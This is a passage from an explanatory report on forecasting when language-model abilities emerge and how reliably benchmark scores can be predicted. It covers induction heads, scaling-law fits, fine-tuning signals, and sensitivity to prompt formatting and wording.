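The earlier copy therefore already had most of what it needed and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The researchers found much the same on three other tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

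This is stronger evidence than showing that the patterns and the skill appeared together, but the researchers tested each task mainly on a single prompt and chose the 16 heads by how much they helped on that prompt. When they compared different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of helpful heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets, so which heads help depends partly on the prompt. The test also can't be used to forecast the skill, because it requires a later copy of the model that already has it.

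Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each cell of a row depended on its neighbours in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention weights on the right cells, the models began to learn almost at once. The rule was easy to learn, but the models had struggled to find which of the many cells mattered.

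Models with more heads learned these tasks better, and the researchers suggest that each head provides a separate chance of finding a useful pattern. If each head had an independent 5% chance, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 32 heads 81% of the time. Real heads are not independent, but this mechanism would explain why the chance of success grows smoothly with size even though each model either finds the pattern or doesn't.

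### A date from the training settings

Induction heads form at a fairly predictable time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences the model processes per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). They fitted the formula

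U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the training step at which induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size and C is the context size. The predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. Three seeds in each of six settings gave similar dates, and in models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer the heads never formed.

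For Pythia, which was trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts induction heads at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Public checkpoints show no induction heads at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones at 2.1 billion, so the prediction is somewhat early but has the right order of magnitude.

This regularity seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that skills appear at random times, and earlier in larger models. The regularity may arise because ordinary text is full of repeated token pairs, which give every run constant practice. Baherwani and colleagues also found that even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, the task closest to what a pure induction head does. Models learned to identify Mary as the recipient much less reliably, and most runs at around 124 million parameters never did.

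### Warning signs during training

A formula based on training settings predicts that an ability will appear at the same step for every seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the step at which each individual run would become able to copy repeated sequences. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. The forecasts relied on the previous-token head, which forms before the induction head that depends on it. Howe made each forecast when a previous-token head's average attention weight on the previous token reached 0.10.

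The rank correlation between the two dates was 0.977, where 1 would mean the runs passed both points in the same order. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time the ability took to appear. With a threshold chosen in hindsight, the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the correct step in all 15 of the others. Howe then committed to the forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. It was right for all 10 wider models trained on less repetitive text and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

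Howe also looked for conditions that would break the method, and found two. In a language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, previous-token heads formed even in models that had no way to learn induction, and the alarm was false in all ten of those runs. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed the false alarms. The method also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, because the delay between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. A proportional rule, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, worked better. For an alarm at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule passed one further test, on five new runs.

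These results contradict the view that sudden abilities always arrive without warning. But the paper is a preprint by a single author who used one consumer graphics card, and it covers one ability in very small models. Howe also knew which internal change to watch, because researchers had worked out years earlier how induction heads form. For most abilities that worry developers, such as carrying out a cyberattack, nobody knows of a comparable precursor.

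### What remains untested in the largest models

Before training, researchers can use repeated small runs to support a forecast such as "a model of this size has a 70% chance of learning the task". Once training has begun, they can use a known precursor to predict when the model in that particular run will learn it. No one has properly tested either method on a frontier model.

Developers usually train their largest models only once, and a single success or failure can't show whether a 70% chance of success was a good estimate. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 210 billion tokens. Each run took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Very large models may learn most skills on every seed, since the share of successful runs tends to rise with size. Luck would then matter mainly for abilities that a model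 can only just learn, which are also the new ones that forecasters most want to predict.

Internal warning signs are easier to try at full scale, because a developer can monitor a single run in progress. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports that nearly all the evidence for such signs comes from studying a finished model, identifying a precursor, and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints. This method does not show how often the same sign would have appeared without the ability following. Howe measured this by training models that were deliberately blocked from acquiring the ability, and argues that a library of such runs would be the most useful thing for large developers to build.

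## Benchmark scores predicted before training

A forecasting method gets a fair test when its users record a prediction before they know the large model's score. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and Meta reported a more general method with Llama 3. Both forecasts were close to the actual scores, but researchers who have since tried similar methods on more benchmarks have had mixed results.

### GPT-4 and the coding problems

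OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss and its performance on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. It based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

They did not extrapolate the share of problems solved. Instead they estimated how often each model solved each problem over many attempts, averaged the logarithms of these pass rates, and fitted

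−(average log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the typical pass rate on a group of problems is 1% for a model with a millionth of the target's compute and 10% for one with a thousandth. The left-hand side falls from 4.6 to 2.3, so it halves with each thousandfold increase in compute. The forecast for the target is then 1.15, a typical pass rate of 32%.

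The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one shown in a graph, was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

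Leaving out the hardest problems made forecasting much easier, since a sudden new ability would show up on problems that small models never solve. An average of logarithms also differs from an ordinary benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have an average pass rate of 50%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 30%. GPT-4 scored 67% on the full HumanEval, and OpenAI published no earlier forecast of that figure.

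### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example was hindsight neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and judges whether the person was right to take it. Someone who risks $100 for a small chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision, even if they win.

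On a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking, accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who extended the downward trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worst. A likely explanation for the pattern is that the solved examples in the prompt were misleading. In all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model could learn to judge a bet by its result. Mid-sized models may have been just good enough to pick up this false rule, while GPT-4 could work out the odds.

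### Llama 3 and the two-step method

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) forecasts the accuracy of the largest Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. That model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta's researchers first trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy.

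Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give formulas for a similar method. They predict the loss L on the correct answers from model size and amount of data, using the usual scaling-law form. The curve for accuracy can be written as

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k·(L − L0)))

Here b is the score expected from guessing, a is the difference between b and the highest possible score, L0 is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k is the curve's steepness. A model with a high loss scores about b, and the score rises towards a + b as the loss falls.

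The largest Llama 3 model did slightly better than forecast, although it used 3,800 times as much compute as any model in the loss fit. Meta extrapolated the accuracy curve much less far, because it also fitted that curve to the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or one forty-fifth of the new model's compute. Meta therefore already had some results from capable models when it made the forecast.

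### How a small error in the loss grows

A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted accuracy. With four answer choices, b is 0.25, and a is 0.75 if a perfect score is possible. The table shows the effect on accuracy when the steepness is 10 and the true loss is 0.05 higher than predicted.

| Forecast loss compared with the midpoint | Forecast accuracy | True accuracy | Error in points |
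|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below | 96.4% | 94.3% | 2.1 |
| At the midpoint | 62.5% | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| 0.3 above | 28.6% | 27.2% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 above | 25.5% | 25.3% | 0.2 |

The last row also shows why fitting the curve to weak models' scores gives almost no information about where accuracy will start to climb. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves a score near 25% by about 1.4 points, so a forecaster can't distinguish 25.5% from 25.3%.

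Loss errors of this size occur in practice. Bhagia and colleagues forecast results on eight multiple-choice benchmarks for two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their loss forecasts were off by 5.2% and 6.6% on average. In the largest of their small models, losses on these tasks were mostly around 1 bit per byte of answer text, so the typical error was several hundredths of a bit per byte.

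Even so, many of their accuracy forecasts were good. The forecasts were based on 16 small models, which together took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. They were within 2 percentage points on MMLU and three common-sense tests, and the average error over all eight benchmarks was about 4 points.

Their worst predictions were on ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta had forecast successfully, where they underestimated the accuracy of both models by about 17% in relative terms. Using the loss on ordinary web text instead of on the correct answers reduced the ARC Challenge error for the smaller target model to 1.4%, but raised that model's error on HellaSwag, one of the common-sense tests, from 1.4% to 4.5%. A forecaster would have to choose between the two kinds of loss without knowing which would work better.

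Bhagia and colleagues also left out two benchmarks because the results were too noisy. For the others, they compared the model's loss on the full text of each answer instead of asking it to pick a letter, because models can't reliably answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. These choices are sensible, but they mean the average error of 4 points applies to tasks and a format that suit forecasting.

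### Probability on the wrong answers

The S-shaped curve uses only the loss on the correct answer. Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that this dependence is a major reason such scores are hard to predict.

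Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 40%. It chooses correctly if it gives each wrong answer 20%, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 50%. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases, so accuracy on a benchmark of such questions could be anywhere from 0 to 100% with the same loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely five model families' results on individual questions followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the available answers, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%. Accuracy followed compute even less closely. Switching to the Brier score did not solve the problem, because that score also depends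 on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

They add that these effects don't simply cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. But a benchmark average can be much more regular than the results on single questions, and the forecasts that came within 2 points suggest it often is. On those benchmarks, the wrong answers probably became less likely relative to the right one in a fairly regular way as models improved.

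One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of every wrong answer separately. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which gives some hope. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a loss that took the wrong answers into account, but their prediction error on MMLU for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

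### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, suggest leaving out the loss altogether, since any error in it carries over into the accuracy forecast. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. The formula resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, but predicts the benchmark score itself.

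They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and then predicted the results of larger ones. The direct forecasts had an average relative error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step method. The 2% figure probably leaves out some of the harder benchmarks, because the errors listed for all twelve average 4.7% and reach 13% on a set of coding problems.

This is good evidence for short extrapolations, since the largest run used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite over a much longer extrapolation. Their average error was more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and amount of data. The teams trained different models and fitted different quantities, so this doesn't settle which method is better, but it is a reason not to assume that the direct formula works over a thousandfold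 increase in compute.

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than guessing. The formula can therefore describe how an ability improves once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

More recent work has looked for a better intermediate measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates the ARC Challenge scores of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model over the course of its training. The typical error was 13 percentage points with an exponential function of the loss, 7 with an S-shaped curve, and 2 with a measure based on how often the right token was among the model's three most likely. But no single method did best on both halves of the ARC benchmark. On ARC Easy, the half with easier questions, a measure of the same kind was off by 5 points and the exponential function by only 0.1.

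### Fine-tuning as an early signal

None of these methods can predict an ability that every available model lacks. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows that fine-tuning can give some information about such an ability, because models that only guess when prompted may do better after fine-tuning on the task. In effect, fine-tuning moves the threshold for beating chance to weaker models, and more training examples move it further.

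They describe performance with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss after self-supervised training, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. They fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

with constants k, α and c. Extending this curve down to the handful of examples that would go into a prompt gives a forecast of the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

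Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks they tried, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They also removed the more advanced copies from the fit to test how far ahead the method could forecast. On MMLU, it could forecast the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 for a test of grammar and 1.9 for a test of common sense.

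Their standard for success, an error of at most 0.1 in the loss, is fairly generous. Under the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, quadrupling compute from 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.07, so a forecast that only just met the standard could be badly wrong about the compute required. However, OpenLLaMA was trained on different text from the models used to fit that law, and many of the errors were well below 0.1.

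They also tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems when prompted. They forecast that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this without a larger model trained on the same data.

Snell and colleagues point out that their method forecasts across about a fourfold increase in compute, far less than the thousandfold increase in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast. A fourfold range would not have covered the step from the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to the largest one, which used about 13 times as much compute. But their method is meant for problems that small models never solve, which OpenAI excluded from its forecast. The method needs a set of training examples for the task, and Snell and colleagues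 warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### How often a simple trend holds

Successful forecasts on a few benchmarks don't show how common predictable benchmarks are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) uses results from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that tested language models on 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly on only 18 of them (39%), following a straight line once the loss was suitably transformed. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, fluctuated too much, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

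Trends also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. RedPajama seemed better when they measured loss on C4 text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten tasks with another team's, and three tasks showed different trends. Performance on CommonsenseQA, for instance, followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in the other, perhaps partly because that study used fewer answer choices.

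The 39% figure counts sudden rises as failures, so it is not a general estimate of how often forecasting works. A forecaster who knew the right S-shaped curve could predict some of those rises. Some apparently missing trends also come from testing too narrow a range of models. One study found no trend on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, but the other covered a wider range of losses and found one. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome many of these problems.

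Still, their result helps explain why other papers look more optimistic. OpenAI left out the hardest coding problems, Bhagia and colleagues left out two noisy benchmarks, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored close to guessing. Each had a good reason, but a forecaster who needs to predict a particular ability can't replace it with one that is easier to predict.

### Experiments with very small models

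Some of the irregularity may come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many random combinations of *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, on models with as few as 4 million parameters. With four combinations per model size, no scaling law for the loss was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The law they fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters correctly predicted the loss at 268 million.

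Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four combinations therefore gives a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Researchers who search too little will underestimate their smallest models by varying amounts, which hides the trend. More searching is practical for small models because one training run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

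Long extrapolations were unreliable even with careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each fit gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss.

They recommend using small experiments to compare model designs rather than to predict abilities. Like Du and colleagues, they treat the loss as a guide to ability when the training data stay the same, so a design that lowers the loss is better even if nobody knows which abilities it will bring. The advice does not cover changes in the data, which developers often make between model generations.

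### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of these forecasts are for models before post-training. Bhagia and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 models even before the last stage of self-supervised training. Developers now use reinforcement learning in post-training to teach models to reason, so these forecasts can miss much of the improvement.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts, reinforcement learning might raise the rate to 60% without making the model any better at predicting web text. A model with the same self-supervised training but no reinforcement learning would still succeed 5% of the time. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' 2025 finding that even some fairly small reasoning models are strong at reasoning.

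Developers could add reinforcement learning to their small models and extrapolate from those, but the trend could be misleading if they kept reinforcement learning's share of compute fixed. In the 2026 experiments on dividing compute between the two stages, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with model size. Extra training can also help small models much more than large ones. When Meta's researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on practice questions for GSM8K near the end of self-supervised training, its score improved by 24%. The same training made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

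A score also depends on how much computation the model uses to answer each problem. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. Extra attempts are useful when there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as running software tests on a program.

Krajewski and colleagues measured this effect on coding problems. They fitted

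log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·(log C)·(log k)

where Q is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, C is training compute, and A, α, β and δ are constants. The last term is needed because extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. On results left out of the fit, the formula was off by about 8% on average in relative terms. Repeated attempts are simpler than one long chain of reasoning, but a forecast for a reasoning model probably also has to specify how long the model may work on each problem.

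The fine-tuning experiments suggest that forecasts that ignore later training can be dangerous as well as inaccurate. Snell and colleagues found that some models showed abilities after fine-tuning that they did not show when prompted. Even if a forecast correctly predicts when prompted models will gain an ability, people may be able to get that ability earlier by fine-tuning a weaker model. If the ability is harmful, developers need to know the earlier date.

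## Scores that change with commas, separators and paraphrases

Tamkin and his co-authors used arithmetic to illustrate how sensitive models are to their prompts. GPT-3 adds much better when the numbers contain commas, an observation that Bommasani and colleagues credit to Gwern Branwen and Matt Brockman, who experimented with GPT-3's prompts in 2020. Although 8302080 and 8,302,080 are the same number, a language model receives them as different tokens, which makes addition harder without the commas.

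### How commas change an addition problem

GPT-3's tokenizer makes tokens out of strings of characters that often occur together in text. According to the blog post *bpe blues +*, these tokens vary in length. A common number such as 2000 can be a single token, while a rarer one may split into two or three tokens at points unrelated to hundreds or thousands. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* points out that GPT-3 therefore probably doesn't add digit by digit, the way children learn to.

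Later OpenAI models split long numbers more regularly, into groups of three digits counted from the left. Commas force the model to group from the right instead. Singh (2024) illustrates the difference with a sum that splits like this:

```
Without commas       With commas
  830 208 0            8 302 080
+ 352 945 6          + 3 529 456
= 118 315 36        = 11 831 536
```

With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. Without them, the groups don't line up, because the answer's first group, 118, starts at the tens of millions, while the first groups of the two numbers start at the millions. The model then has to combine digits from the middle of different tokens.

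Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Error rates fell by a factor of 11 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4.

Developers can remove this problem by splitting numbers into single digits, as Google did for PaLM. But most score changes caused by rewording or reformatting a prompt have no such simple explanation.

### Formats and separators

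In 2023 Sclar and colleagues measured how details such as capital letters, spaces and separators affect scores. They found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, according to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). That is the largest gap they found, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is. A year later, Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, using more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that the choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

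These experiments used models that are now old, but newer models show similar effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, and kept the examples and questions the same. On MMLU they obtained these scores:

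| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 8.8 |

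The choice of separator could put any of the compared models in first place. A forecaster who measured how much Llama improves between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but used different separators for the two sizes, could find a gain of anywhere from 12 to 47 points.

The standard deviation is a better basis for comparing studies than the gap between the best and worst prompt. The gap tends to grow with the number of prompts tested. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average gap is about 9 points with five prompts and 16 with thirty. A single bad prompt can also account for most of the gap. GPT-4o has the largest gap in the table, at 46 points, but one separator, the question mark, accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. Without that separator, GPT-4o's standard deviation would be about 5.7, similar to Qwen's and Gemma's.

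Su and colleagues deliberately used a plain test procedure that was not tuned to maximize any model's score. It may exaggerate the effect, since the models seem to have misread the layout of the prompt. They evidently could answer many of the questions they had got wrong, because adding one line that named the separator raised the larger Llama's average score on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%, and Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%.

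The separator also affected the models' attention. In a simpler task, the prompt listed pairs of keys and values, and the model had to return the value for one key. The smaller Llama's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the separator. Its attention score for the correct key was 25% higher when line breaks separated the pairs than when spaces did. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that copying skills depend on attention to the right position, but doesn't explain why one character directs attention better than another.

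### Synonyms and rearranged sentences

Users are unlikely to separate examples with a closing bracket, but they do phrase the same question in different ways. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on questions that a language model had rewritten in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for instance from active to passive.

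Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for rearranging sentences. But some of the synonyms also made questions harder for people. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. In the synonym version, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student who knows the standard terms might hesitate. The 7.7-point drop therefore reflects some loss of information as well as sensitivity to wording. Models may also have seen the original questions during training, in which case rewriting them removes an unfair advantage.

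Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. The correlation seems to come mostly from the smallest models, which had few correct answers to lose. A Gemma model with 270 million parameters scored only 13.3% on the original questions and slightly higher with synonyms. The 18 models that originally scored above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, with little sign that size mattered among them.

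The other two benchmarks were SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA, a set of open-ended medical questions. On both, larger models tended to lose less, and rewriting the questions changed the order of models more than it did on MMLU. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD when synonyms replaced the original words. On MMLU, nearly all models lost a similar amount, so their order hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore rank models well even when its absolute scores depend on the wording.

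### Comparing two models

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give an extreme example of a changed ranking. When they labelled the answer options on ARC Challenge with numbers instead of letters, the order of four open models reversed completely. A made-up example with five prompts shows how this kind of thing can mislead a tester, and what to do about it:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
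|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 68% | 6 |
| 2 | 58% | 66% | −8 |
| 3 | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| 4 | 70% | 64% | 6 |
| 5 | 71% | 65% | 6 |
| Average | 69% | 66% | 3 |

A tester who uses only prompt 2 will conclude that model B is much better, but one who uses any of the other four will conclude that model A is better. If the tester reports all five scores, readers can see that A is usually ahead but has one bad prompt, while B varies less. A is probably the better choice for someone who can choose the prompt carefully, though someone whose customers will type all sorts of things may prefer B.

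A's average lead across the five prompts is 3 points, but the leads vary so much that this average has a standard error of 2.8 points. The tester would need more prompts to be confident that A is better on average. Testing every question with every prompt soon takes a lot of computation, so Polo and colleagues (2024) developed a more efficient method for estimating the distribution of scores across many prompts.

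The best prompt on one sample of questions is often not the best on another, so reporting only the best prompt doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts each for two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and tested three small open models on five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, no prompt came first in more than three of the five samples. For one model on MMLU, a different prompt came first in every sample.

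The clearly bad prompts did badly on nearly every sample, so a small test can still eliminate them. To choose among the good ones, the researchers suggest lowering each prompt's average score by an amount that grows with how much its score varies between samples. In the 18 settings they tested, this method led to a better prompt than the plain average in six and a worse one in four, so the benefit is modest.

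### How much comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Many test programs take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D is most probable as the next token, instead of scoring a full answer. If the model was about to write "The answer is B", nearly all the probability is on "The", and the probabilities of the four letters may not match the answer it would have given. Other programs search the output for an exact phrase and mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently. A change of prompt can therefore lower the score by changing the form of the reply, even when the answer is the same.

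To test this, they gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates. They scored the replies with the usual programs, where these existed, and then with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was only about half a point. They also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but that must be a mistake, because twelve scores with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart.

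The order of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings from different templates, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. For the four open models on ARC Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was about 0.96 with both methods, because its usual scoring program already recognises different ways of writing the same expression.

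This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can produce large swings, but less convincing evidence that wording hardly matters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, agreement between rankings of the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's main figure for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes three commercial models, and rankings agree more easily when some models are much better than others.

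Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers, so these results don't depend on a scoring program. For 73% of the questions, a model's answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The share was 86% on ARC Challenge but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, which had the hardest questions, so on nearly half of those the model was right with some templates and wrong with others.

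Such changes can nearly cancel out in an average score. Suppose that on a test of 200 questions, a model's answers to 104 never depend on the prompt, and each of the other 96 has an independent 50% chance of being right with any given prompt. The score would have a standard deviation of only about 2.4 percentage points across prompts, although the prompt affects nearly half of the answers. Different random seeds had a similar effect in the Pythia models.

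Sadrieh similarly found that a wording that helps on one question often hurts on another, and that few wordings are best or worst on every question. Across four models, this interaction between wording and question accounted for an average of 54% of the variability in individual results. The choice of wording may therefore matter little to a developer who wants a good average score, but a user who asks one important question has more reason to rephrase it and check that the answer stays the same.

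Other experiments support a middle position. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers by exact match and by similarity in meaning. Synonyms lowered the average exact-match score by 4.2 points and the average similarity score by 1.8. The scales are not quite comparable, but more flexible scoring evidently reduced the effect without removing it. On the medical questions, a language model graded the free-text answers, and synonyms still lowered the average score by 1.25 points out of 50, though the drop was statistically significant for only nine of the 23 models. Rigid scoring probably isn't the main reason commas affected addition, because most of the GPT-3.5 sums marked wrong would have to be correct but in an unexpected format, which seems unlikely.

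### Measuring sensitivity inside the model

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, avoid the scoring problem by looking at how combinations of words affect the probability of the correct answer. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. The researchers hide words from the model in every possible combination and measure v, the log-odds of the correct answer. The joint effect of two words is

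I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

If v is 1.5 with both words, 0.1 with "green" alone, 0.2 with "hand" alone and 0 with neither, the joint effect is 1.2. The same approach works for larger groups of words.

They then change a small detail of the prompt and check whether the effects stay the same. For each group of words, the change is

2·|I₁ − I₂| / (|I₁| + |I₂|)

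where I₁ and I₂ are the effects under the two prompts. This is 0 if the effect is unchanged and 2 if it reverses direction. One question asked which animal does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt, the model switched from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, a change of only 0.03 on this scale. The effect of the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, a change of 2.

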